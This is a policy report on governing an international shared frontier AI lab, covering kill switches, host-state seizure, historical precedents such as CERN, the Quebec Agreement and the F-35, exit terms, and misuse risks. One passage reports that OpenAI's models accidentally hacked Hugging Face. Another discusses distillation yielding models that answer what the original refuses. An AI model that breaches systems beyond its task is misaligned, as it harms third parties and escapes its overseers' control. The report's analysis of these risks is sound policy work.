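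Staying at the frontier would be harder. A lab of this size might use half its chips for 100 days on its largest run, performing about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations. The remaining partners could repeat that run in about 139 days if they linked all their spare chips. Canada alone would need 11 months. The partners' sites should therefore have direct connections that do not pass through the United States.

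The chips would be useless without the weights, the training code and people who know how to use them. Partners need up-to-date copies of the code outside the United States, enough key shares to unlock the weights, and secure sites. If Canada had the only site outside the United States approved to run the model, its 500,000 chips could cover all eight partners' essential services with 80,000 to spare, but the other seven would depend on Canada.

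Under this layout, the United States would also lose access to half of the lab's compute if it withdrew. It would lose none if all the data centres were in the United States.

### Kill switches and chips that need several approvals

Forethought proposes giving every founder a kill switch. The simplest version cuts the data centre's power. This needs only ordinary equipment, but soldiers who hold the building can turn the power back on.

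Belfield describes two controls that would work inside the chips instead. With remote enforcement, an extra processor on each chip needs regular signed certificates from another party, and the chip slows down or stops if they don't arrive. With multiparty control, the veto mentioned earlier, a new training run needs every party's approval.

If certificates lasted a week, a host that seized the lab could use its chips for at most a week. If the host could access the weights, that would be long enough to copy them to other chips, which the United States has plenty of. Multiparty control would prevent the host from starting another frontier run on the lab's machines, though the host might get around this by disguising a large run as many small jobs. Multiparty control would not stop the host from using a finished model.

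Belfield also suggests checking where chips are by measuring how quickly they respond to a signal. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so moving a chip 1,000 kilometres further away would add at least 10 milliseconds to the signal's round trip. This could reveal that a host had moved some of the lab's chips, but not that it was misusing chips it had left in place.

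A kill switch is also dangerous, because a member could threaten to use it in a trade dispute or a hostile state could hack it during a war. If each of nine founders had a 1% chance a year of triggering its switch wrongly, the lab would face an 8.6% chance each year of at least one wrongful shutdown. If three founders had to act together, the chance would fall to about one in 12,000, assuming their mistakes were independent. At the earlier assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, shutting down 3 million chips would waste $144 million a day. The switches should cover only training sites, so nobody can use them to turn off another country's hospitals.

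It also matters who issues the certificates. Belfield proposes remote enforcement mainly to disable smuggled chips, so governments that control chip exports would want to issue the certificates themselves. If Washington issued them, it could switch off a data centre in France that ran on American chips. A lab without the United States as a member should refuse chips with this feature unless its own members issue the certificates.

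The on-chip controls are not ready. In 2024 Belfield expected them to need more research before manufacturers could build them into new generations of chips. Nvidia, the largest manufacturer, has also opposed the idea. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because attackers could exploit them. For now, partners would have to rely on power switches, their own engineers at the site, and chips in other countries.

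### What CERN and ITER got from their hosts

Law cannot stop a determined host government from interfering, but it can make interference slower, more public and more damaging to the host. CERN's headquarters agreement with Switzerland, the *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), gives strong protection. Swiss officials may not enter CERN's land or buildings without the express consent of its director general. No public authority may search, requisition or confiscate its property. Switzerland must also admit CERN's staff whatever their nationality, and a similar duty would help a lab whose foreign researchers could otherwise lose their visas.

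The agreement makes a large exception, however, for Switzerland's right to take any useful precaution for its own security. If Switzerland uses this right, it has to contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow and agree on measures to protect CERN's interests. Switzerland can also end the agreement with two years' notice if talks on revising it fail.

CERN later expanded across the border and made a separate agreement with France in 1965. A further protocol aims to give CERN equal treatment in all its member states because its people and equipment increasingly move between them (Overheid.nl, 2007). A shared lab should have such protection in every member state from the start.

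Switzerland had little to fear from hosting CERN because the laboratory's founding treaty, the *Convention for the establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (Tractatenblad, 1953), rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available.

ITER, in southern France, is closer to a frontier AI lab because it uses sensitive technology. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires ITER to follow French law on nuclear safety, licensing, environmental protection and protection from malicious acts. ITER's council needs the consent of Euratom, the European body that is its formal host, to make decisions on these matters.

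In January 2022, the French regulator withheld approval for welding together the first two sections of ITER's reactor vessel, a step that ITER considered irreversible (Perrier 2022, *Tokamak assembly hold point*). The regulator wanted more evidence about the concrete slab under the reactor, the radiation shielding and some sections that did not fit exactly. These were reasonable requests, and partners in an AI lab should want a regulator to make similar ones. But a host could also use the same powers to stop a training run it disliked, on the pretext of safety.

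A separate immunities agreement makes ITER's buildings inviolable and largely protects its property from seizure. It also lifts import and export restrictions on goods for official use, except those consistent with ITER's rules on safety and non-proliferation. ITER's founding agreement adds that no member has to transfer technology in breach of its own export controls. If a shared lab's charter had included that provision, the June cut-off would have been lawful under it. The United States is a member of ITER but not a party to the immunities agreement, so it might not accept even these protections for a shared lab.

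The comparison suggests what the drafters of a shared lab should ask for:

| Issue | CERN in Switzerland | ITER in France | What a shared lab needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to the site | Only with the director general's consent | Buildings are inviolable | The same, with partners' staff on site as witnesses |
| Seizure | Forbidden | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | A ban that also covers weights, code and keys |
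| Export controls | No restrictions on publications | National controls still apply | An exemption for members and for staff from member countries |
| Safety rules | CERN must help the authorities enforce police rules | French law applies | Published rules, identical for the host's own companies |
| National security | Switzerland may take any useful precaution | The agreement has no general exception, but French security rules apply | Suspension for seven days, then joint consent |
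| The host's departure | Two years' notice | The host may not withdraw | Enough notice to replace the host's data centres |

### Britain and the American bomb

Britain's wartime partnership with the United States failed when the United States, as host, wanted the work for itself, a situation CERN and ITER have never faced.

Britain began serious work on an atomic bomb before the United States did, but could not afford the huge plants while it was fighting a war. On 19 August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to pool their efforts and avoid duplicating those plants. Most of them would be in the United States. The text in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) contains these main promises:

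- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else, or give information to others, without the other's consent.
- The two countries would fully share scientific research, but share information on large plants only under special arrangements.
- The US president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.

A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the work. The consent clause was honoured in 1945, when Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. A footnote in the U.S. State Department's published records confirms that the agreement required Britain's consent.

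Roosevelt and Churchill went further in September 1944, when they signed a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, promising full military and commercial collaboration after the war unless both countries agreed to end it. The note was so secret that after Roosevelt's death in April 1945 the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, according to the U.S. State Department. The Secretary of War had to ask the British for a photocopy.

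The promises soon began to break down. In November 1945 the new leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with Canada calling for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how differently Truman and Attlee understood that phrase. Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war and now deserved help with its own reactors. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it included designs for plutonium plants. American officials also worried that such plants would be too exposed to attack in Britain.

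Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. It severely restricted the sharing of atomic information with any foreign country, including Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, so it passed the Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised.

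When leading senators learned of the British right of consent, they were disturbed and, according to the U.S. State Department, pressed strongly for its removal. Britain had one strong source of leverage left, its uranium ore. The two countries had been splitting new ore equally since July 1946, and Britain had more than it could use while the American programme was running short. In late 1947 Washington reopened negotiations, largely to get the ore.

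The resulting arrangement of January 1948 replaced the Quebec Agreement. It cancelled the earlier atomic agreements with a few exceptions, none of which preserved the British right of consent, according to The President and the Bomb's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952). Arneson reports that the United States consistently received most of the available ore after that. Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, but only as far as each country's laws allowed, and the McMahon Act kept those exchanges narrower than Britain wanted.

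By then Britain had decided to build its own bomb. A small group of ministers approved the project in January 1947, and Britain tested the weapon off Australia in October 1952. Close nuclear cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb.

A shared lab could fail in the same way. A president or prime minister can promise partners access, but a legislature that has not approved the promise may later forbid that access, perhaps without realising that the promise exists. Vague wording makes this easier because "full cooperation" can mean almost anything, so partners should have the agreement list the models, code and technical information they will receive. Britain's uranium led the Americans to resume negotiations but did not restore the original terms, and Britain took nearly six years to prove that it could build a bomb alone.

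### What the host's legislature should approve

In the United States, ratifying the agreement alone would not be enough. Many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty. The president can also withdraw or limit immunities granted to international organisations under a 1945 law.

Partners should ask Congress for a separate law with at least these provisions:

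- The lab needs no export licence to supply models to members, or to employ researchers from member countries.
- The government may not use priority orders to displace the lab's work.
- Any security suspension ends after seven days unless the members extend it.
- Partners can go to an American court if an agency breaks these rules.

Congress could still repeal the law, but that would normally need a public vote in both chambers and the president's signature, which would give partners some warning, unlike the June order. A president might also ignore the law and defend the decision in court, where judges are often reluctant to question claims about national security. Partners therefore still need machines elsewhere.

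European hosts should pass similar laws, since a French or German government could also invoke national security. No partner should start closing its national programme until these laws are in force in every country that hosts a training site.

### American chips and Leicht's counter-threat

A lab could own all its data centres, keep them outside the United States and still depend on the US government for access to chips, because Nvidia and its main competitors, AMD and Google, are all American. Leicht thinks an export ban on chips would be very easy to impose because the legal powers exist, the supply runs through one American firm and other American customers would gladly buy the chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that their plan assumes continued access to these chips, and that reducing that dependence would take a parallel investment in chip-making.

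A chip ban would work more slowly than the June cut-off. Installed chips would keep running, unless they needed an American licence. If 5% broke down each year and the lab could not replace them, it would still have 86% after three years, but it would fall behind competitors who kept buying newer chips. If the lab had ordered 3 million chips in equal yearly deliveries over four years, a ban after the first year would leave it with 750,000. Leicht expects the US government to become more likely to intervene once the project starts to succeed. The lab should therefore get as many chips and spare parts as it can early on, even though early chips become outdated sooner.

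Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington stopped chip sales to the lab, the lab's members would restrict supplies that American AI companies need. These include ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, raw materials and, if East Asian countries joined, memory chips. Leicht thinks this would work better than ordinary threats involving ASML because a whole coalition would back it and it would put pressure on Nvidia, which needs those supplies to stay in business and has influence in Washington. The coalition would ask only for sales to continue, which the US government might accept if it did not expect the lab to succeed.

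That last condition is a weakness, since the shield would become less reliable just as the lab approached the frontier. The threats differ in how quickly they would work. A ban on new ASML machines would mainly slow the expansion of chip factories, which would keep using the machines they already have. ASML could do more damage by refusing to service those existing machines. Withholding memory would hurt much sooner, because every advanced AI chip needs it and South Korean companies make most of it, but Leicht doubts that South Korea would reliably join. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego.

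Leicht calls the shield a highly risky bet. It would use up leverage that Europe could otherwise spend on bargaining for access to American models, and the Netherlands would suffer much of the harm if the threat failed. The coalition would at least have to agree in advance on what would trigger the restrictions and how to compensate companies that lose sales. Otherwise, Washington could offer the Dutch government a separate deal before the restrictions took effect.

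## Write the terms for leaving, expulsion and breach

If Washington can tempt the Netherlands with a separate deal over machine exports, it can also offer a member enough to leave the lab. The exit terms largely determine how attractive such an offer is and how much a partner can recover if the others cheat.

Easy exit protects a partner and gives its complaints more force, because the others know it can leave. But Hirschman, from whom Belfield takes the terms "voice" and "exit", also warned that members who can leave easily may not bother to argue. Departures can also break up the lab. If it costs 125 billion dollars a year, which is Leicht's estimate spread evenly over four years, and two members that each pay 12% leave, the rest have to pay 32% more, which may drive out another member. Those who leave also take home researchers who know the lab's methods and could soon be working for a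 rival.

### Why Leicht would lock the money in

Leicht wants members to commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a way a defector cannot reverse, because Washington may try to buy them off one at a time. The lab would be most vulnerable to defections before it had a frontier model to deploy, when members would pay a great deal and get little back. If the lab succeeded, governments could sell some of their shares to private investors, but a government that left early would lose its shares.

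A general right to refunds would also be hard to honour, because the lab spends its money on chips and salaries. If it had received 100 billion dollars and had 15 billion left unspent, one departing member that had paid 15 billion could empty the account. Nervous members would each want to leave first, like depositors in a bank run.

But the threat of losing its shares is weakest when the lab is in trouble, because the member then expects them to be worth less. Suppose a member's shares would be worth 60 billion dollars if the lab reached the frontier and nothing if it failed. At even odds they are worth 30 billion, and an American offer worth 10 billion is not tempting. If the odds of success fall to 10%, the shares are worth 6 billion and the offer looks better.

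It is also weak against a state that hosts a data centre. On Leicht's estimates, each installed chip costs nearly 100,000 dollars. In the earlier example Canada hosted 500,000 of the lab's chips, so it could leave with hardware worth more than 45 billion dollars even if it lost all its shares. The agreement should oblige a departing host to keep running the site for the lab for a few years, or to let the lab remove the chips. If Canada refused, the others could withhold their key shares, which would leave Canada with the chips but no new models.

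A cautious partner worries instead about the capital it cannot recover, which in the joining calculation adds to its loss if the guarantees fail. If every partner that leaves loses its money whatever the reason, the lead state can break its promises knowing that the partner cannot afford to go. The penalty for leaving should therefore depend on who broke the agreement. Britain's experience with Galileo and Turkey's with the F-35 show that the drafters have much else to settle in advance.

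### Britain and Galileo's secure signal

Britain lost its full role in Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, because it was leaving the EU. Besides an open signal, Galileo has the Public Regulated Service (PRS), an encrypted signal for governments and armed forces. British companies had helped build the satellites' payloads, the ground control system and the PRS software.

In January 2018, two years before Britain left the EU, the European Commission's secretary-general wrote that British involvement in certain security discussions could "irretrievably compromise" the system. By May, according to the UK government's *Technical Note*, the Commission was excluding Britain from talks on the system's development after 2019. Contracts also required companies to plan for moving sensitive work out of Britain, which discouraged British bids. The Commission's reason was that EU rules bar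 non-members from developing the secret technology, and Britain would soon be a non-member. The Centre for European Reform (2018), a think tank, observed that the dispute had damaged goodwill before security negotiations began.

Britain had a weak claim to its money. In December 2017, Britain and the EU agreed to leave the EU's space assets out of the Brexit financial settlement. The UK government said it had accepted this on the basis that Britain would keep full access, but the sentence it quoted from the agreement does not include that condition.

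The EU offered Britain use of Galileo's PRS under a security agreement. Britain also wanted to examine the design, attend the security meetings and make the security modules for receivers. Its cybersecurity centre and defence ministry concluded that the armed forces should not use signals Britain had not been fully involved in developing, according to the Royal Institute of Navigation's *UK to abandon secure Galileo* (2018). A government that left a shared lab but kept using its models would have the same problem, because it could no longer check them for hidden instructions.

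Prime Minister Theresa May gave up the attempt on 30 November 2018. Merrick (2018), in *Brexit*, estimated that 1.2 billion pounds of investment was at risk and that a British replacement would cost 3 to 5 billion. SpaceWatch.Global put the investment at up to 1.4 billion. Britain allocated 92 million pounds to its own system but scrapped it in 2020, according to The New World's *UK’s £5bn ‘vanity project’ sat-nav system scrapped*. No refund from the EU is publicly known.

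Britain had warned that excluding its companies could cost the EU up to a billion euros and delay Galileo by up to three years. It had reason to choose high figures, but even the prospect of such a loss did not change the Commission's position. A partner in a shared lab should not assume that its usefulness will get it good exit terms later. If the lab belongs partly to the EU, the agreement should also say what happens to a member that leaves the EU but wants to stay in the lab.

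### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey joined the F-35 programme in 2002 and planned to buy up to 100 aircraft. Its companies made more than 900 of the parts and had 6% to 7% of the industrial work, according to Newdick (2026), in *Turkey’s F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s*. Turkey then bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system that Washington feared would help Russia study the stealth fighter. The first equipment arrived on 12 July 2019, and five days later the United States carried out its threat to remove Turkey from the programme, Janes reported. The Turkish Foreign Ministry called the step unilateral and complained that nobody had answered its proposal for a working group with NATO.

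Turkey says it had paid 1.4 billion dollars. The US Air Force took over six aircraft that Turkey had formally accepted but that were still in the United States, according to Janes. Al-Monitor (2024) reported that Turkey was still asking for its money back that March.

The Pentagon official Ellen Lord said that Turkey would lose more than 9 billion dollars in projected work, according to The Express Tribune. Moving that work elsewhere would cost the United States 500 to 600 million dollars, so Turkish industry stood to lose at least 15 times as much as the American government would spend. Turkey lost its aircraft at once, but Turkish companies went on making parts for the programme until about 2022 because the Pentagon needed time to find other suppliers.

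Leaving voluntarily would also have meant losing the work. The programme's 2006 memorandum lets any partner withdraw with 90 days' notice if it pays the extra costs its departure adds to shared contracts. A Canadian official said in testimony on openparliament.ca that a departing country's existing contracts would run out and it would get no new ones.

Turkey may now return to the F-35 programme. President Trump moved to lift sanctions on it in July 2026, according to Cook, Fraser and colleagues' *Sometimes you get along with the toughest people* (2026). On 1 December he said Turkey had agreed to give up its S-400s and would get the aircraft, according to ABC News' *Trump says Turkey has agreed to remove Russian defense systems* (2026). The State Department told Newdick that its position had not changed. Congress has forbidden any transfer while Turkey has the S-400s, and requires a certification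 and a waiting period after they are gone. Turkey wants its original 100 aircraft on the initial contract terms, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump says US will supply F-35 jets to Türkiye*. It has also signed an agreement for 20 Eurofighters and is developing its own fighter.

A shared lab could easily have a similar quarrel, for instance over a partner that installs Chinese equipment near a data centre. The founding agreement should list the purchases that would justify expulsion, so that a government knows the rules before it signs a contract with another supplier. It should also state what an expelled member must do to rejoin. Turkey has waited more than seven years, and its return still depends on the president and Congress.

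### The clauses for three kinds of departure

A member may leave by choice, the others may expel it for breaking the agreement, or it may leave because they broke it. These illustrative terms treat the three cases differently:

| Clause | Voluntary exit | Expulsion | Exit after the others' breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 months | 30 days' suspension while a panel investigates | None, once the breach has lasted 90 days |
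| Capital | Nothing back, except at a review date | Nothing back | 25% to 100%, depending on how long the breach lasts |
| Access to models | Until the notice period ends | Ends at once, with 90 days' grace for hospitals and power grids | 24 months after leaving |
| Copy of an older model | One no better than the best open-weight model | None | The last version it received, in a sealed facility |
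| Code and know-how | Code at least a year old | None | Current code |
| Staff | May return, but do no frontier work for a year | May return, but do no frontier work for a year | May return and start work at once |
| Promise not to build | Ends a year after departure | Ends three years after expulsion | Ends at once |

A year's notice gives the other members time to replace the departing member's money. During that year, the departing member's officials should keep using the models, but its researchers should leave the teams building the next model. The European Commission made a similar distinction when Britain was leaving the EU. No earlier agreement had covered this, so the two sides spent much of 2018 arguing about it.

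An older model adds little danger if it is no better than one anyone can download. It would still be useful to a departing partner, whose own adaptations work only with the lab's model. A wronged partner needs a better model than that. If the partner has no approved site for a sealed copy, another member should run the model for it.

Researchers who leave will still know the lab's methods, even if the lab withholds its code. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement. At that rate, a country working only from year-old code would need about three times as much compute as the lab to match it. Its returning staff would know how to close much of that gap, which is why the table includes a one-year ban on frontier work for them. The ban is hard to enforce once they are home, especially if their own government wants them to ignore it.

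A government also cannot order its researchers back. Leicht would spread the lab across several cities, partly to attract staff, so some researchers would already live in the departing country and might stay there. Their contracts should allow this, and a host state should not be able to use security clearances to stop the others from returning.

If a state that leaves voluntarily were released from its promise immediately, it could take the lab's methods and start a rival. Binding it forever would make leaving almost pointless. Releasing it after one year is a compromise, but a state that has left can turn inspectors away, so the remaining partners need to withhold something it wants. If it leaves at a review date with a refund due, they can pay the refund in instalments, and only while it admits inspectors.

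The accused member should have no vote on its expulsion. Expulsion could require an independent panel to find a listed breach and six of the other eight founders to agree. Expelling the lead state would achieve little because that state would keep the data centres on its territory. The partners would do better to leave together as wronged members and continue the lab at the other sites.

### How the refund should rise

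A wronged partner should recover more of its capital the longer the breach lasts. In this example, it can recover 25% after 90 days, 50% after 180, 75% after 270 and all of it after a year. During the first 90 days, it relies on the remedies in the supply guarantee.

Suppose a partner has paid in 20 billion dollars. Staying is worth 30 billion if the lab keeps its promises, but only 5 billion after a serious breach. Two more years of access are worth 8 billion, and Washington offers benefits worth 10 billion if the partner leaves a working lab. All the amounts are illustrative (billions of dollars):

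| Who gets a refund and continued access | Leaving a working lab for the American offer | Leaving a year into a breach, without an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Every leaver | 10 + 20 + 8 = 38 | 20 + 8 = 28 |
| No leaver | 10 | 0 |
| Only a wronged partner | 10 | 28 |

If every leaver gets them, the partner takes the American offer even while the lab is working, because leaving is worth 38 and staying is worth 30. If no leaver gets them, the partner stays even after a breach, because staying is still worth 5 and leaving is worth nothing. If only wronged partners get them, the partner stays while the lab keeps its promises and leaves after a breach.

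The member that broke the agreement should pay the refund, since otherwise the innocent members would lose a partner and their money. The lead state would then owe this partner another 5 billion dollars every quarter, which would give it a strong reason to repair the damage early.

The partner, though, might want the dispute to last until it could claim the full 20 billion, so its share should stop rising if it refuses a repair the panel considers adequate. A partner that has secretly accepted an American offer might also look for a trivial breach to leave as the injured party. Only listed breaches should count, such as a long loss of access, a better model hidden from partners or the seizure of a site. A partner that caused the loss of access itself, for instance by turning away inspectors, should have no claim.

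The lead state could restore service on day 89, wait a week and cut it off again. Counting all the days of breach in any two-year period would prevent this. The lead state could also accuse the partner of a violation and try to expel it before the partner claimed its refund, so the members should not be able to expel a partner until the panel has ruled on that partner's complaint. A slight fall in quality is harder to deal with, because it might never reach the level that counts as a breach.

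### Arbitration, escrow and automatic remedies

The refund and the access depend on someone being able to deliver them when the lead state refuses to cooperate. There are three main ways to arrange this:

| Method | Time to act | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitration | Weeks for an emergency order, often years for a final award | Neutral people decide disputed facts and sums | The loser may not pay |
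| Escrow | Days, once the conditions for release are met | A third party already holds the money or code | The third party may wait for proof or give in to pressure |
| Automatic remedy | Hours to weeks | Nobody has to agree | A false alarm can set it off |

Iran's dealings with the United States show the difference between winning a claim and having money set aside to pay it. Their 1981 settlement after the hostage crisis created a tribunal in The Hague and put $1 billion of Iranian money into an account at a Dutch bank to pay Americans who won their cases. Iran had to top up the account when it fell below $500 million. There was no such account for Iran's own claims. Iran had paid the United States $400 million for weapons that never arrived, and it got the money back only in January 2016, with $1.3 billion in interest.

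Partners should therefore ask the lead state for a deposit before they contribute. The deposit could hardly cover every partner's contributions. A deposit of 15 billion dollars would repay three-quarters of what the partner in the example had paid, but only a tenth of the total if all the partners left after contributing 150 billion between them. Money held in escrow also can't be spent on chips. The partners should keep the deposit outside the United States and in a currency other than the dollar, because the US government can freeze dollar payments that pass through American banks.

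Escrow is cheaper for code. Software customers commonly have an independent agent keep a copy of the source code and release it if the supplier goes out of business. The lab could deposit its training code every three months and have outside engineers test that it works. If the agent also held the encrypted weights, it should not hold the key, because having both would make it another target for thieves.

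Neither arbitration nor escrow would have helped much during the 19-day cut-off of June 2026. Even an emergency arbitrator might have taken two weeks to issue an order that Washington could ignore. Only an automatic remedy is fast enough when members lose access. It should be limited to steps that the members can undo, such as switching to another site, blocking payments or lifting a training limit. Releasing current code is irreversible, so a standing panel should first confirm the breach within 30 days. Arbitrators can settle the final sums later.

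These terms work only with assets that the lead state does not control. The United States could decide what happened to Turkey's six aircraft because they were on American soil.

### Review dates

A partner that expects to renegotiate has less reason to leave. Intelsat's interim agreement provided for renegotiation. According to Forethought, the new terms had to protect the members' investment and let all members contribute to policy. An interim agreement for a shared lab needs the same conditions, or a majority could use the renegotiation to wipe out a partner's shares.

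Smaller members can influence such talks. At Intelsat, the final text grew out of a compromise that Japan and Australia proposed. But the talks began in February 1969, four years before the new terms took effect, and Leicht's budget covers only four years.

A shared lab could instead have a three-year interim agreement, with talks starting after two years. The drafters have to decide what happens if the talks fail. If the old terms continue, a lead state that likes them will stall. A better default would give every partner 60 days to leave with half its capital, and would release those that leave from their promise after one year. The lead state would then risk losing partners if it refused to compromise.

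Washington could save its best offers for those 60 days, and several members might leave at once. The lab could reduce this risk by requiring six months' notice, giving the remaining members the first right to buy a leaver's shares, and spreading the payments over five years. Partners should also keep their reserve teams until they have come through the first review, because a three-year agreement is too short to justify closing a national lab completely.

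## Compare whole packages for the risk of weapons misuse and leaks

A reserve team, a sealed copy of the model and current code in escrow all protect a partner if the agreement collapses. They also spread dangerous tools and knowledge. Outsiders can steal the weights, a member can misuse a model it has every right to use, and researchers can take home methods that later help a weapons programme or a rival lab. Each right affects these dangers differently:

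| Right | Theft by outsiders | Misuse by a member | Know-how carried home |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy the partner can alter | Much higher | Much higher | Higher |
| A sealed copy on its territory | Much higher | Slightly higher | About the same |
| Versions with fewer refusals | Slightly higher | Much higher | Slightly higher |
| Its researchers in the training teams | Higher, through insiders | Lower, because they are witnesses | Much higher |
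| Nearly unlimited queries | About the same | Slightly higher | Higher, if it trains a model on the answers |
| A share of the key | About the same | Lower, because it can refuse to unlock the model | About the same |

Partners can ask for key shares without making the lab much more dangerous. They should think harder before asking for the others.

### What a member could do with the models

Cyberattacks are the most immediate danger. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's models accidentally hacked the AI company Hugging Face, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. An intelligence agency could deliberately do far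 more harm with a version that rarely refuses requests.

More than 100 companies warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of those companies sell cyberdefence, but a joint statement from the Five Eyes countries gave a similar timetable in June, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

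The evidence on biological weapons is more mixed. In a 2025 test of practical virology problems by the non-profit SecureBio and its partners, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%, twice the average of expert virologists answering questions in their own fields. But when the research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus, those with AI models from mid-2025 did no better overall than those with only the internet. Both studies tested models that are now well out of date. The second also offers little reassurance about misuse by a government, which can hire biologists with laboratory experience.

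All nine founders in Forethought's plan are democracies, but a later government in one of them could use the model to hack a neighbour, spy on journalists or begin a weapons programme. Filters can flag this misuse if the model runs on machines the lab monitors, but nobody else will see it if the member has its own unfiltered copy. Forethought's draft treaty defines a "secure" model partly as one that nobody could realistically alter into an unsafe one. A model would stop meeting that definition as soon as the lab gave each partner a usable copy.

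Versions with fewer refusals also give more people the means to cause harm. If each of nine members named three agencies with 200 users each, 5,400 people would have access, and a thief would need only one of their accounts. The lab can reduce this risk by removing refusals only in the subjects each team needs, since a team looking for software flaws doesn't need help with biological viruses.

### What leaves with staff and answers

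William Penney and Klaus Fuchs were both in the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Penney went home and led the design of Britain's own bomb, and Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Better vetting might have caught Fuchs, but it would not have stopped Penney, because he broke no rules.

A shared lab would train many people like Penney. It could divide up the work to limit what each of them learns, but partners also want their researchers to see enough to notice a hidden model. A reasonable compromise would let those researchers know which models exist and how well they perform, while small mixed teams handle the methods behind the most dangerous abilities.

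A partner can also use the model's answers for distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek improved several small models with about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its larger R1 model. A civil service with 100,000 users asking 20 questions a day would receive that many answers in less than half a day, so limits on volume would not stop a partner from collecting enough material.

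Outsiders also distill models, which means training their own model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A distilled model is usually weaker than the original, and its maker still needs chips and a good model to start from. But it may answer requests the original would refuse, because its maker chooses which answers to train on.

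The lab could make copying harder by hiding the model's step-by-step working, which is especially useful for training other models. The filters that watch for misuse could also look for systematic questioning. The agreement should count any model trained on the lab's answers towards the limit on national training, or a partner could use distillation to get round that limit.

### Who heard about the codebreaking discoveries

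The cryptography findings of late 2026 show how unevenly news of a dangerous discovery can spread, even among allies. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them means moving to newer standards based on different mathematics. The companies are withholding their methods.

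AI had already shown some skill at finding cryptographic weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attack affected no system in use.

The US government heard about the more serious findings months before the public did. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and a Commerce Department testing centre about their unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

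The government asked the labs to pause their cryptography research, partly because it feared China might steal the work. Anthropic's research has been on hold since October and Google's since November, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the NSA also wanted the labs to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated with it.

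Britain's cyber agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). The agency has not revealed when it learned. The American internet company Cloudflare also received a briefing, but its chief executive could not share the details, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026).

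The NSA warned the public on 2 December without naming the companies or the affected algorithms. Two days later, EU countries were worried that the US was not telling them everything, according to Зеркало.az's summary of a Politico report, *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026). An American internet company may therefore have known more than several allied governments.

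The Jerusalem Post reports that the NSA is considering rules that would give it the first look at significant codebreaking results and require US security clearances for researchers doing sensitive work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. If they applied to a shared lab in the United States, partners' researchers could lose access to their own project, and their governments would learn of such a discovery only when Washington chose to tell them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government should decide "who sees what when". A shared lab's founding agreement would have to specify which government decides, or set fixed rules for access instead.

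### A rule for dangerous discoveries

A disclosure rule for a nine-member lab might have six steps:

1. Researchers who find a serious weakness in widely used systems stop work on it and tell the lab's security panel within 24 hours. The panel has five experts, each from a different member.
2. The panel checks the finding within seven days. The method does not leave the lab.
3. The panel tells two named officials in every member government, at the same time, what to protect and how urgently.
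4. It also tells those who can repair the weakness, such as software maintainers and standards bodies.
5. The lab publishes a warning, without the method, within 60 days. Any delay beyond that needs joint consent.
6. No member may use the weakness to attack anyone.

Under this rule, every member would hear of a discovery within about eight days. But the panel's experts would know sooner, and some would probably tell their own governments immediately. The lab could hardly leave the NSA off the panel, because VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency able to handle an unexpected encryption crisis.

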